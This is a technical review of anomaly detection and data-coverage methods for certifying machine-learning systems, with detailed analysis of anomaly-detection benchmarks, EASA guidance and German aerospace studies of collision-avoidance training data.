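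Most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is correct. If one input in 10,000 is invalid, and a rule with a 1% false-alarm rate catches every invalid input, a million inputs produce 100 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Bates and colleagues proved that conformal p-values can limit the expected share of false alarms among the rejected inputs in a batch, even though all the p-values depend on the same calibration set.

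In *When Identical Rows Disagree*, Deng (2026) checked the false-alarm rate on 100 real data sets. Across 691,385 evaluations of held-out normal records, the measured rates stayed close to the chosen ones. This is good evidence that the false-alarm guarantee holds for randomly divided data, but Deng notes that it doesn't cover changes over time. The guarantee also fails if the calibration set comes from the same narrow collection campaign as the training data. If both sets lack snow at 1 °C, the system may raise an alarm whenever that common condition occurs.

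The guarantee does not cover missed detections either. A rule that scores inputs at random has a false-alarm rate of exactly 1% but detects only 1% of invalid inputs. Finding out which scores detect broken dependence requires experiments with known invalid inputs.

### Dependency anomalies in ADBench

Han, Hu and colleagues (2022) compared 30 detectors in *ADBench*, including 14 unsupervised ones, which used no labelled examples of anomalies. The researchers also simulated four kinds of anomaly from 47 real data sets to find out which detectors suit each kind.

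For the dependency anomalies, each data set's original anomalies were discarded and a vine copula was fitted to the normal records, with the marginal distributions estimated using kernel densities. Normal test records were sampled from this fitted model. Anomalies were sampled from a version with all the dependence between inputs removed, so each input of an anomaly looks ordinary on its own.

The researchers trained the detectors on 70% of the records, including some anomalies, and tested them on the rest. They ranked the detectors by the probability that each would score an anomaly higher than a normal record.

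| Anomaly | How the researchers made it | Best unsupervised detector |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency | Removed the dependence between inputs | Nearest-neighbour distance, followed by LOF |
| Local | Multiplied the covariances of a fitted mixture of normal distributions by 5 | LOF |
| Global | Drew each input evenly between 1.1 times its minimum and 1.1 times its maximum | Nearest-neighbour distance |
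| Clustered | Multiplied the average of the normal records by 5 | One-class support vector machine, which fits a boundary around normal data |

Three of the unsupervised detectors, HBOS, COPOD and ECOD, treat each input independently. HBOS, for example, scores how rare each input's value is and adds up the scores. The average of such a sum depends only on the inputs' marginal distributions, so dependency anomalies and normal records have nearly the same average score.

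For dependency, local and global anomalies, most detectors that used labelled anomalies did worse than the best unsupervised detector. Han and colleagues suggest that a partial set of labels does not capture all the ways such records can be abnormal. That seems plausible for dependency anomalies, because inputs can be inconsistent with one another in many ways.

However, a dependency anomaly may be a valid combination. If two altimeters' readings have a correlation of 0.95, drawing each reading independently still produces many pairs that agree by chance. A Mahalanobis threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate accepts about 49% of the independently drawn pairs. Most of the accepted pairs are plausible readings, but the benchmark counts every one as a missed anomaly.

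The vine copula is also a limitation because most vines can't represent the rule that links two generators to a warning light. The simulated normal records therefore probably contain little dependence of that kind, and the good result for nearest-neighbour distance is only weak evidence that it can recognise invalid combinations that appear only when three or more inputs are considered together.

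### Benchmarks since 2025

Recent papers still use the same simulated anomalies. *Investigating Mask-aware Prototype Learning for Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports that its detector clearly outperformed the others on dependency and clustered anomalies. *LLM as an Algorithmist* (2025) compares the four kinds of anomaly using a single hepatitis data set, which has only 80 records in ADBench. In *Anomaly Detection via Mean Shift Density Enhancement* (2026), Kar, Bordoloi and colleagues move each record step by step towards denser regions and score it by the total distance it travels. Their method outperformed 13 others on average across anomaly types and noise levels, but a method can do well on average and still do poorly on dependency anomalies.

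In *MacrOData*, Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026) built a much larger benchmark of 2,446 data sets. They argue that the real anomalies in ADBench are mostly extreme on many inputs at once, like records with random noise added. This would explain why simple distance methods detect them so well. The argument is indirect, because they infer the kind of anomaly by looking at which detectors succeed. It also does not apply to the simulated dependency anomalies.

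The new benchmark trains detectors only on normal records, which is closer to how engineers would set up a monitor. It also includes more severe dependency anomalies. In 160 simulated data sets, the researchers either swapped or reversed the percentiles of about a third to two thirds of each anomaly's inputs. Reversing turns the 98th percentile into the 2nd, so if two altimeters both read high, reversing one makes it read low. The marginals stay the same because reversed percentiles are still uniform.

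In another 160 data sets, they broke or reversed some of the causal links between inputs. The table gives average ranks among 14 detectors, where 1 is best. The last row is for anomalies with unusually large variation in some inputs.

| Anomaly | TabPFN-OD | EGMM | OutFormer | DTE-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentiles reversed or swapped | 1.57 | 2.48 | 2.52 | 3.61 |
| Causal links broken or reversed | 3.10 | 3.40 | 6.76 | 7.66 |
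| Variation increased | 8.40 | 4.70 | 1.34 | 5.71 |

TabPFN-OD predicts each input from all the others and uses the average prediction error as its score. This method directly tests how inputs depend on each other. In principle it can catch the faulty warning light, because the light can be predicted exactly from the two generators together. Ding and colleagues caution that the underlying prediction model was already trained on many kinds of dependence, which may make the first two rows easy for it.

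EGMM fits several mixtures of normal distributions and rejects records with low density. It did well in all three rows, which supports density thresholds as a general-purpose rule. Its average rank across all the simulated data sets was 3.40, compared with 4.92 for LOF and 6.77 for nearest-neighbour distance, which performed best on dependency anomalies in ADBench.

OutFormer needs no training on the user's data, because its developers trained it in advance on simulated data sets. *From Zero to Hero* (2026) reports that it had the best results on ADBench, and it also had the best overall rank in the new benchmark. Several researchers helped develop both OutFormer and the new benchmark. OutFormer did much worse on broken causal links, which shows that a detector with a high overall rank can still be a poor choice for one kind of broken dependence.

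These results only compare detectors with each other. A detector can rank first and still miss most invalid inputs at a 1% false-alarm rate, so engineers need to measure the miss rate on invalid combinations relevant to their own system.

### Convex hulls with many inputs

The hull rule fails when there are many input variables. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue from theory and experiments that with more than 100 dimensions, a new point almost never lies inside the hull of the training data, even if it comes from the same distribution.

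A short calculation shows why. Suppose all the inputs are independent and standard normal. A new record can lie inside the hull only if at least one training record reaches as far from the centre in the same direction, because every point in the hull is a weighted average of training records and cannot reach farther than all of them. With *d* inputs, a new record is typically about √*d* from the centre, but the standard deviation of the training records in any one direction is still 1. The table shows the average number of training records, out of 10,000, that reach far enough.

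| Inputs | Typical distance of a new record | Training records that reach as far |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 | 127 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 8 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 0.000000008 |
| 100 | 10 | 8 × 10⁻²⁰ |

With 20 inputs, a record at the typical distance has at least a 96% chance of lying outside the hull, so the rule would reject almost every valid record. With ten inputs, it may also reject many, because a record can lie inside the hull only if at least one training record reaches far enough, and even that doesn't guarantee it.

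Dependence between inputs makes the problem less severe, because the records then vary in fewer independent directions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) limits its version of the claim to data of high intrinsic dimension, where most of the volume lies near the boundary. If there are more inputs than training records, the rule still fails even when the inputs are dependent, because the hull is completely flat in at least one direction and even slight noise puts a new record outside it.

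There are two main replies to this result. Balestriero and colleagues themselves conclude that lying outside the hull is a poor indicator of whether a model will generalise, since models often work well on such inputs. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) uses distance to the hull instead of a yes-or-no test of membership. CIFAR-10 test images lie outside the hull of the training images, and shuffling the pixels in all the images leaves the test images outside but much farther away. Distance therefore distinguishes real structure from random data even when membership does not.

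A team can use this distance as the score for a conformal p-value, which returns the false-alarm rate to the chosen level. The plain hull is still workable for an ODD with only a few parameters, and engineers also use it to measure coverage, but it accepts invalid points on the inside of a curve, as in the pressure example.

### Density thresholds with many inputs

Density thresholds can fail in the opposite way, by accepting inputs unlike the training data. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reported that neural networks trained to estimate the density of CIFAR-10 images, which show animals and vehicles, gave higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. For one type of normalizing flow, the researchers showed that this would happen whatever parameter values the network learned.

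The same thing can happen even when the density is exactly correct. Suppose valid records have 100 independent standard normal inputs. Their squared distance from the centre averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. Suppose a fault then halves every deviation from the average, so the squared distance averages 25. The density is exp((100 − 25)/2), or about 2 × 10¹⁶, times as high for a typical faulty record as for a typical valid one. A rule that rejects only low densities therefore accepts almost all the faulty records.

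Density is highest at the centre, where every input has its average value, so a set of sensors stuck at their average readings would get the highest density. Yet valid records almost never come close to the centre, because density measures probability per unit of volume and there is very little volume there.

*Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) warns that fitting the training data better does not guarantee better detection. It also claims that a good approximation of the true distribution would give foreign data a low density, but the example above contradicts this. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the failure is most common when the foreign data are simpler than the training data, just as images of house numbers are simpler than varied photographs.

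Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed rejecting inputs whose density is unusually high as well as those whose density is unusually low. In the example with 100 inputs, this means accepting records with squared distances between about 67 and 140. That range includes 99% of valid records and excludes the faulty ones, whose squared distances are around 25. The researchers report that their test solved several of the difficult image cases, but not all.

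The two-sided rule still reduces each record to one number, so one bad pair can go undetected among many ordinary inputs. Suppose two of the 100 inputs are altimeters with a correlation of 0.95, and one reads 0.7 standard deviations high while the other reads 0.7 low. The pair's squared Mahalanobis distance is 19.6, which valid readings exceed only 0.006% of the time. If the other 98 inputs are typical, the record's total is about 118, which 11% of valid records exceed. A separate check of the altimeter pair would catch the fault. A team that adds several such checks can apply the Bonferroni correction.

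Density thresholds therefore remain useful for a moderate number of input variables, as the EGMM results show, but high density alone is not evidence that an input is valid. The 2018 paper did not settle whether its finding comes from a flaw in the networks or from a limit of density itself in high dimensions, but the example with an exact density shows that better networks alone cannot remove the problem.

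### Rare inputs and invalid ones

A high score means that an input is unlike the training data, but the input may still be valid. Jennings and colleagues found that snow at 4.5 °C is ordinary in dry air but very unlikely in nearly saturated air. If the training data contain no snow above 3 °C, a detector may give both cases the same high score. An engineer who knows how humidity affects snow can tell them apart.

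If the system does not measure humidity, the two inputs are identical, and no detector can separate them. Deng examined the 690 public data sets of real anomalies in the 2026 benchmark and found that 137 had at least one test anomaly identical to a normal training record. The effect on scores was usually small, and identical records kept the best achievable ranking score below 0.99 out of 1 in only 29 data sets. Telling identical records apart requires another measurement, such as humidity.

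Explicit constraints and a learned score therefore provide different information, and engineers can use the combination to decide what to do.

| | Ordinary score | Unusual score |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint broken | Accept the input | The input may be rare but valid, or it may break a rule that nobody wrote down |
| Constraint broken | The training data may contain the same error, or the constraint may be wrong | The input is probably invalid, for example because of a sensor fault |

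Inputs in the top right cell take the most work to handle. When one arrives, the system can hand over control or switch to a simpler backup, but someone has to examine the recording afterwards. If the condition is real and inside the ODD, it belongs in the training and test data. If it is impossible, the engineers can add the missing constraint.

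## Aviation case studies on separate and joint checks

Engineers who want approval for a machine-learning system in an aircraft have to convince a regulator that their data are representative and complete. In the published case studies, checking each input separately gives very different results from counting combinations of inputs.

### What EASA asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in 2024. The paper sets objectives for companies seeking approval and suggests "anticipated means of compliance" for many of them. The following items concern whether the data match the operational design domain (ODD).

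| Item | What the company should show | How it treats the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| DA-07 | Experts have reviewed the ODD parameters, their ranges and their interdependencies | Together |
| DM-07-1 | The data are complete, for example because enough points fall in each small box of the input space | Together |
| DM-07-2 | The data follow the right distribution | Together in the definition, one at a time in the usual tests |
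| DM-08 | The test data cover the whole ODD, with the necessary completeness and representativeness | Not specified |
| LM-16 | The evaluation of the trained model covers all pairs of ODD parameters | In pairs |

Under DM-07-2, data should be "uniformly (according to the right distribution) and independently sampled from the input space". The input space has one dimension per input, so this criterion applies to the joint distribution. But for parameters such as altitude and time of day, EASA suggests the Z-test, the chi-squared test and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which engineers normally run on one input at a time. A dataset can therefore pass all three tests on every input without meeting the criterion.

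For images and other high-dimensional data, EASA describes a more general tool, a function that takes a data set and returns the probability that it comes from the right distribution. This probability has to be high for data sets from that distribution and low for others. To test whether the function responds to dependence between variables, a team could include data sets with correct marginals but shuffled pairings in the second group.

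One of EASA's suggestions for checking completeness could mislead a team whose inputs depend on each other. It involves plotting the data on two or three principal components, expecting the points to fill the plot evenly, and treating clusters and empty spaces as possible gaps. But an empty space may be a region where the input combinations are invalid. For the five devices that share an electrical supply, only 1/120 of the box formed by their individual ranges is valid, so data spread evenly across it would be a sign of a faulty simulator. Thinning out clusters also changes how often each condition occurs in the data, which can make the data less representative.

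EASA allows a company to define its operational design domain (ODD) so that the range of one parameter depends on the value of another. A company that writes these limits down can use them to decide which combinations of parameter ranges have to contain data.

The concept paper is preparation for formal rules and is not definitive guidance. The rulemaking runs under task RMT.0742, which EASA expected to draw on a research project called MLEAP. In 2024 a joint working group of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE was still writing the corresponding industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines yet specify which tools and methods to use.

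The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) draws on more than 80 references and describes trials of selected methods on images and on data for drone collision avoidance. The consortium found that no single method was enough to assess completeness and representativeness, and that every method still needed rigorous expert analysis.

### Flight-regime durations in ForMuLA

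EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* describes a 2023 study with the equipment maker Collins Aerospace. The system was a neural network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings on an aircraft, for use in ground maintenance.

According to Stefani and colleagues, the ForMuLA researchers compared the duration of each flight regime (a phase of flight such as hover or cruise) with a normal distribution prescribed in the ODD. Their main example was the chi-squared test. They also used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, the Lilliefors test (a version for normal distributions whose mean and standard deviation are estimated from the data) and the Anderson–Darling test, which gives more weight to the tails.

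The researchers reported that the tests could reject data that visually matched the target. They also reported that changing the significance level changed the result but needed its own justification, and that some bins had small or zero expected counts, which made the chi-squared test less reliable on their limited data.

A more basic limitation is that these tests do not check how the durations combine within a mission. Two sets of missions could have the same distribution for each duration even if long hovers go with long cruises in one set and never do in the other. A bearing that wears faster after a long continuous load would age differently in the two sets.

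Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) also checked combinations of inputs. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, they describe crossing mission patterns with operating environments and inspecting the resulting distribution by eye. This is a joint check, and an empty cell in a small table is easy to see. But it involved only two categorical inputs and had no numerical criterion for how many examples a cell needs.

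### Collision-avoidance data, one input at a time

In August 2026, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center published a more detailed separate check of data for two neural networks that help aircraft avoid collisions. VCAS issues vertical advisories, such as climb or descend, and HCAS issues horizontal ones. Earlier simulations supplied 1.97 million rows of data for each network. The simulated encounters begin about 55 seconds before the closest approach, and the aircraft starts to avoid the other aircraft, called the intruder, at about 30 seconds.

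Each input needs its own target distribution. The team's procedure bases it on real operational data if they exist. Otherwise, it falls back on representative simulations, then a physically motivated assumption, and finally expert knowledge or existing standards. If none of these is available, the procedure flags the input as undefined. In the case study, the team relied on expert knowledge and engineering assumptions. It chose a normal distribution for the aircraft's vertical rate because extreme climbs and descents are rare. It chose a uniform distribution for the time to closest approach because a recording at a fixed rate contains the same number of rows for each second of the countdown.

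To compare the data with a target, the team divided most inputs into 100 bins and calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

*D* = Σ *P*ᵢ ln(*P*ᵢ/*Q*ᵢ),

where *P*ᵢ is the target's share in bin *i* and *Q*ᵢ is the data's share. An empty bin would make *D* infinite, so the team gave each empty bin a share of one in a million. This choice matters. If one of 100 equally likely bins is empty and the rest match, *D* is 0.08, but with a floor of one in a billion it is 0.15. On the team's rating scale, the first is "Good" and the second "Moderate".

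The direction of the divergence also makes *D* respond only weakly to impossible values, because bins with a target share of zero add nothing to the sum. If 4% of the records are impossible and the others match the target perfectly, *D* is −ln(0.96), or about 0.04, which is "Excellent" on the team's scale.

The other measure was Cramér's V. The team's stated formula is *V* = √(*χ*²/*n*), where *χ*² is the chi-squared statistic and *n* is the number of records. This is the same as Cohen's *w*. (Some versions of *V* also divide by one less than the number of bins before taking the square root, which makes no difference with two bins but a large one with 100.)

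| Rating | Divergence *D* | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.05 | Below 0.10 |
| Good | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Moderate | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Poor | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.40 |
| Fail | 0.50 or more | 0.40 or more |

EASA sets no such thresholds, so these are the team's own guidelines. An input counts as representative only if every bin contains at least one record and both measures are within tolerance, for example "Good" or better.

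The team dropped the chi-squared test itself because it rejected even the time to closest approach, as expected for such a large sample. The other results follow.

| Input | Target | Bins filled | Divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS relative altitude | Normal | 89.65% | 1.0382 (Fail) | 0.1682 (Good) |
| VCAS own vertical rate | Normal | 64.35% | 1.5507 (Fail) | 0.2357 (Moderate) |
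| VCAS time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.0002 (Excellent) | 0.0013 (Excellent) |
| HCAS range to intruder | Uniform | 100% | 0.0236 (Excellent) | 0.0212 (Excellent) |
| HCAS bearing | Uniform | 99.41% | 1.1164 (Fail) | 0.2782 (Moderate) |
| HCAS relative heading | Uniform | 95.29% | 1.1599 (Fail) | 0.5563 (Fail) |
| HCAS intruder speed | Uniform | 100% | 0.0444 (Excellent) | 0.0202 (Excellent) |
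| HCAS time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.0019 (Excellent) | 0.0060 (Excellent) |

Relative altitude shows why filling the bins isn't enough. The records fill nearly 90% of the bins between −2,800 and 2,800 feet, but most records lie within 500 feet of zero, while the target is spread much more widely. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that the target is partly responsible for this mismatch, because realistic encounters concentrate at small relative altitudes.

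### An error in the effect sizes

The published values of Cramér's *V* do not fit the stated formula. For VCAS's time to closest approach, a *V* of 0.0013 with 1.97 million records implies a chi-squared statistic of at most 1,970,000 × 0.0013², or 3.3. With 100 bins, the test rejects only if the statistic exceeds about 123, so the data would have passed. Yet the team reports that the p-value was many orders of magnitude below 0.05 for every number of bins it tried.

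The two measures also contradict each other. Suppose the data's share in each bin differs from the target's by a small relative error *δ*ᵢ, so that *Q*ᵢ = *P*ᵢ(1 + *δ*ᵢ). Then

*D* = −Σ *P*ᵢ ln(1 + *δ*ᵢ) ≈ −Σ *P*ᵢ*δ*ᵢ + ½ Σ *P*ᵢ*δ*ᵢ².

The first sum is zero because both sets of shares add up to 1. The second sum is *V*², so *V*² is about twice the divergence. For the range to the intruder, *V* should therefore be about √(2 × 0.0236), or 0.22. The published value is 0.0212, about a tenth of that.

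The team probably also divided by the square root of one less than the number of bins, which is √99, or 9.95. The paper's discussion supports this, because it describes *V* as normalised by the degrees of freedom as well as the sample size. Multiplying by 9.95 turns 0.0212 into 0.21, close to the expected 0.22. The correction also works well for HCAS's time to closest approach (0.060 against an expected 0.062), but only roughly for VCAS's (0.013 against 0.020). It fails for the intruder's speed, which has 20 bins (0.09 against 0.30), so something else must differ too.

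If the explanation is right, four ratings change.

| Input | Published V | Corrected V |
|---|---|---|
| VCAS relative altitude | 0.17 (Good) | 1.67 (Fail) |
| VCAS own vertical rate | 0.24 (Moderate) | 2.35 (Fail) |
| HCAS range to intruder | 0.02 (Excellent) | 0.21 (Moderate) |
| HCAS bearing | 0.28 (Moderate) | 2.77 (Fail) |

A rough independent check supports the change for altitude. Suppose the target's standard deviation is 933 feet, a third of the distance from the centre to the limit, and 90% of the records lie within 500 feet of zero. Only 41% of the target distribution lies within that range. Even with two bins, inside and outside 500 feet, *V* is 1.0, and adding more bins can only increase it.

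The correction also affects the paper's argument for using two measures. Stefani and colleagues say that the measures agree whenever every bin is filled, and that empty bins inflate the divergence for altitude, vertical rate and bearing. But bearing has almost no empty bins, and one empty bin out of 100 adds less than 0.1 to its divergence of 1.12. After the correction, all three inputs fail on both measures. The measures disagree instead about the range to the intruder, even though every bin for that input is filled.

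That disagreement comes from the rating scales. A small mismatch with a divergence just below 0.05 is "Excellent" on the divergence scale, but its *V* is about 0.32, which is "Poor" on the *V* scale. Engineers who use both measures should at least derive one set of thresholds from the other.

The bin counts contain a smaller inconsistency. With 100 bins, the share of filled bins has to be a whole percentage, so 64.35% is impossible. The figures for bearing and relative heading both fit 170 bins, with 169 filled for bearing and 162 for relative heading. With that many bins, the correction factor would be 13 instead of 9.95, and bearing would still fail.

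### What the separate targets leave open

Even with correct arithmetic, this method would accept impossible combinations. In HCAS's data, the aircraft flies at 865 feet per second and the intruder at up to 868, so they can close at no more than 1,733 feet per second. If they are five seconds from a near-collision, they can be at most about 8,700 feet apart. But the ODD allows ranges up to 56,000 feet and times from 0 to 55 seconds, with a uniform target distribution for each. A simulator that drew range and time separately would match both targets, yet about 29% of its records would require a closing speed above the maximum.

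A joint test needs a joint target, which the team has not specified. Multiplying the separate targets would treat the inputs as independent, and the simulator above would match that target exactly. Before running the test, someone has to describe how range, time and speed are related, either with a physical formula or with a distribution fitted to encounters.

Vertical rate and time are similarly related in the vertical data, because the aircraft starts its avoidance manoeuvre about 30 seconds before the closest approach. A team could fix the shortage of high vertical rates by adding records of aircraft that climb steeply in the last 20 seconds, then restore the uniform distribution of times by adding records of level flight earlier. Both marginal distributions could then be correct even though the data still contained no aircraft climbing steeply 35 seconds before the closest approach.

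Stefani and colleagues state that the joint density of the operational design domain (ODD) is outside the scope of their study, and they leave combinations of parameters to a separate completeness check.

### Counting combinations

That check is the subject of the team's other 2026 paper, which again uses 1.97 million rows of VCAS data. Stefani and colleagues propose five steps:

1. Group related parameters if possible, for example by merging the type and intensity of precipitation.
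2. Identify how the remaining parameters depend on each other, and whether the relationship follows from physics or has to come from data.
3. Use these relationships to remove combinations that are infeasible or not critical.
4. Divide each parameter into bins, with narrower bins where safety is more sensitive to its value.
5. Count how many of the remaining combinations contain at least one record, and list the empty ones as new scenarios to simulate.

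VCAS has five inputs, so the case study skips the first step. It also uses equal bins within each range.

| Input | Range | Original bins | Bins used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | 9 options | 9 | 1 |

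The last column shows by far the largest reduction. The original bins give 55,296,000 combinations, and fixing two inputs leaves 192,000. The researchers fixed the intruder's vertical rate because the intruder flies level in all their scenarios. They fixed the previous advisory because it keeps successive advisories consistent and does not describe the geometry of the encounter. But the network receives both inputs, so its output can depend on them. A combination may count as covered even if the previous advisory was to climb in all of its records and to descend in none.

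### The altitude limit

The researchers then removed combinations with two rules. The first asks whether the aircraft can still reach the intruder's altitude in time. A near mid-air collision here means a vertical separation below 100 feet. The intruder flies level, so the separation cannot shrink faster than the aircraft's maximum vertical rate of 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second. With *τ* seconds left, a collision is possible only if the relative altitude is at most

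*h*_max = 100 + 53.3 *τ* feet,

up to the ODD's limit of 1,500 feet. Ten seconds before the closest approach this is 633 feet. From about 26 seconds upwards, the whole altitude range remains relevant.

If the intruder could also climb or descend at 3,200 feet per minute, the separation could shrink twice as fast. The limit at ten seconds would then be 1,167 feet, and the rule would remove far fewer combinations. The size of the reduction therefore depends on the earlier decision to keep the intruder level.

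The second rule removes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically because the lower one is descending or the higher one is climbing.

| | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Before the rules | 192,000 |
| Removed by the altitude limit | 39,168 |
| Removed because the aircraft are moving apart | 76,416 |
| Remaining | 76,416 |

The paper gives only the totals, but applying both rules at the midpoint of each bin reproduces them exactly. The second rule removes half of what remains after the altitude limit, because half of the vertical-rate bins represent movement away from the intruder.

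### Impossible or only uncritical

The simulated flight records covered 6,455 of the original 192,000 combinations (3.36%) and 2,001 of the 76,416 that the rules left (2.62%). The other 4,454 covered combinations are therefore among those the rules removed. Coverage is slightly higher among the removed combinations, at 3.9%, probably because an aircraft that has just avoided a collision is moving away from the other one.

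The rules removed many combinations that can occur. For example, a relative altitude of 1,500 feet five seconds before the closest approach is possible, but the researchers excluded it because it cannot lead to a collision. A company would have to defend that judgement about which conditions matter separately from any claim about what is physically possible.

The altitude limit is easy to defend in this way, at least while the intruder flies level, but the rule about aircraft moving apart is not. Suppose the aircraft is 50 feet above the intruder and climbing at 100 feet per minute, ten seconds before they pass. It gains only 17 feet, so the two pass 67 feet apart, which is still a near mid-air collision. Stefani and colleagues state that their reduction discards no safety-relevant combination, but if vertical rates stay constant, about 470 of the combinations this rule removes result in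 near mid-air collisions. These are a small share, but they include some of the most dangerous conditions in the ODD.

The altitude limit also allows for the aircraft changing its vertical rate to any value up to the maximum, while the other rule assumes that an aircraft moving away will continue to do so. The network's own advice can break that assumption. An aircraft 500 feet above the intruder and climbing is safe until the network wrongly advises it to descend. With 20 seconds left, it could lose more than 1,000 feet. Engineers who leave such conditions out of the test data cannot find this kind of fault.

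### Separate bins and joint cells

One German study checked each input separately, and the VCAS data filled between 64% and 100% of each input's bins. The other checked the inputs jointly, and the data filled about 3% of the combinations. These percentages are not directly comparable because the studies used different altitude ranges (±2,800 and ±1,500 feet), time ranges (40 and 60 seconds), and numbers of bins.

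The number of bins explains most of the difference between separate and joint coverage. Inputs with 100, 32 and 60 bins have 192,000 combinations. A set of 100 well-chosen records can fill every bin of every input but cover at most 100 of those combinations, or 0.05%, so complete separate coverage guarantees almost nothing about joint coverage.

Joint coverage is low even though the dataset averages about ten rows for each of the 192,000 combinations, because successive rows from the same encounter are very similar and the scenarios repeat similar manoeuvres. This is unsurprising, since the researchers did not design the scenarios to cover the ODD. The result is useful in practice because it lists the 74,415 empty combinations, which separate checks could not have identified.

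Filling those gaps with one new record per empty combination would change the marginal distributions only slightly, because the new records would make up 3.6% of the enlarged data set. If each new scenario produces many rows, the share could be much larger, and the team would have to repeat the separate check. The team's procedure includes this repetition but does not guarantee that both checks will eventually pass.

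Having data for a combination of inputs is little evidence that the network works there. If the network gives a wrong advisory in 10% of the conditions within that combination, a test on one random record has a 90% chance of missing the problem. Stefani and colleagues therefore describe coverage as necessary but not sufficient.

### Covering pairs and larger groups

Combinatorial testing is a compromise between checking each input's bins separately and checking every combination of all inputs. Pairwise coverage requires every combination of values for each pair of inputs to appear in at least one test. Three-way coverage requires the same for each group of three inputs, and so on.

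Three yes-or-no inputs have eight combinations, but four tests are enough to cover all pairs of values. The four valid states of the generators and warning light are one such set. Testing only these states achieves full pairwise coverage with half the tests, but omits every state in which the light is wrong.

The reduction is much larger for VCAS. With all five inputs and their original bins, there are 55,296,000 full combinations but only 19,280 combinations of two values. Each test covers ten of these, one for each pair of inputs. Covering them all takes at least 6,000 tests, because altitude and time alone have 100 × 60 combinations. Pairwise coverage would therefore let the team vary the two inputs that it fixed. EASA also mentions this level of coverage under LM-16.

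For ten inputs with ten bins each, the requirements grow as follows.

| Coverage | Combinations to cover | Minimum number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 4,500 | 100 |
| Groups of three | 120,000 | 1,000 |
| Groups of six | 210 million | 1 million |
| All ten inputs | 10 billion | 10 billion |

The usual argument for checking only combinations of a few parameters comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) analysed failures in medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. Depending on the system, a single parameter triggered 29% to 68% of the failures, one or two triggered 70% to 97%, and up to three triggered 89% to 99%. No failure needed more than six parameters to trigger it.

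The NIST data are good evidence about ordinary software, where a fault often sits in a branch that runs only when a few conditions hold. The percentages may not apply to a neural network, which has no such branches for individual parameters and whose output can depend on all the inputs at once. The data also describe faults in programs rather than faults in data, such as invalid combinations.

A test generator that is given only the valid pairs of input values may fill in the remaining inputs with values that make the whole test impossible. It therefore needs the full constraints, including those that involve three or more inputs. It can then also leave out pairs that no valid test can contain.

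Pairwise coverage also doesn't measure how often combinations occur. Diemert and colleagues' CACTus framework combines pairwise coverage with expert judgement to produce a manageable set of scenarios. Stefani and colleagues point out that the framework doesn't measure how well those scenarios represent the operational design domain.

### Coverage without bins

Bins are partly arbitrary, so Hirschle and colleagues (2024) looked for ways to measure coverage without them. One candidate, as Stefani and colleagues summarise the results, was the convex hull of the data. The hull gives a clear boundary, but adding records inside it does not change that boundary, so a large hole in the middle of the data can go unnoticed.

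Another approach was to draw a sphere around each record and add up the volumes. The result depends heavily on the radius and can exceed 100%. For example, in a square with sides of length 1, ten circles with a radius of 0.2 have a total area of 1.26, or 126% of the square's area, even if they all overlap in one corner.

Hirschle and colleagues proposed two measures, including one based on a kernel density estimate. The estimate is low where few records are nearby, so it can locate gaps as well as measure them. Engineers could then generate synthetic data for those sparse regions. The results also suggested that the estimate scales better than the hull.

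However, some sparse regions are impossible in reality, so a team that fills all of them automatically will generate invalid combinations. The team first needs physical knowledge, such as the altitude limit for VCAS, to rule out the impossible regions.

### Whether to leave out improbable combinations

Engineers disagree about how to treat combinations that are possible but very unlikely. Strict completeness requires the data to cover every valid combination, however rare. Stefani and colleagues generally follow this rule, in line with EASA's demand for coverage of the whole ODD. Other researchers prioritize by likelihood. For example, Höhndorf and colleagues use vine copulas to focus on realistic combinations, and Cotroneo and colleagues choose software tests according to how often the inputs occur in use.

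The main argument for leaving out improbable combinations is that covering everything equally puts most of the effort into conditions that few aircraft will ever meet. With many inputs, equal coverage is also impossible. Stefani and colleagues accept this as a limitation of their method. They would allow a filter based on likelihood, but only if the certification authority agrees.

Leaving out rare combinations can be risky because their probabilities add up. For example, 100,000 combinations that each have a probability of one in ten million make up 1% of operation. Any limit should therefore apply to the total probability of everything left out.

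The probabilities are also uncertain. If a combination never occurs in *n* independent records, its probability may still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Showing that a region has a probability below one in a million therefore takes about three million independent records with no occurrence. A fitted model can give a lower figure, but that figure depends on the model's assumptions about dependence between inputs. If the team fits the model to data that lack the combination, the model may give it a low probability only because the data collection missed it.

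Filtering out improbable combinations is also a problem for collision avoidance systems, because they exist to handle an extremely improbable combination, two aircraft on course to collide. A filter based on all flying hours would remove nearly every encounter that matters. The relevant probability is conditional on an encounter being under way. Even then, a rare combination may deserve more tests than a common one if its consequences are worse.

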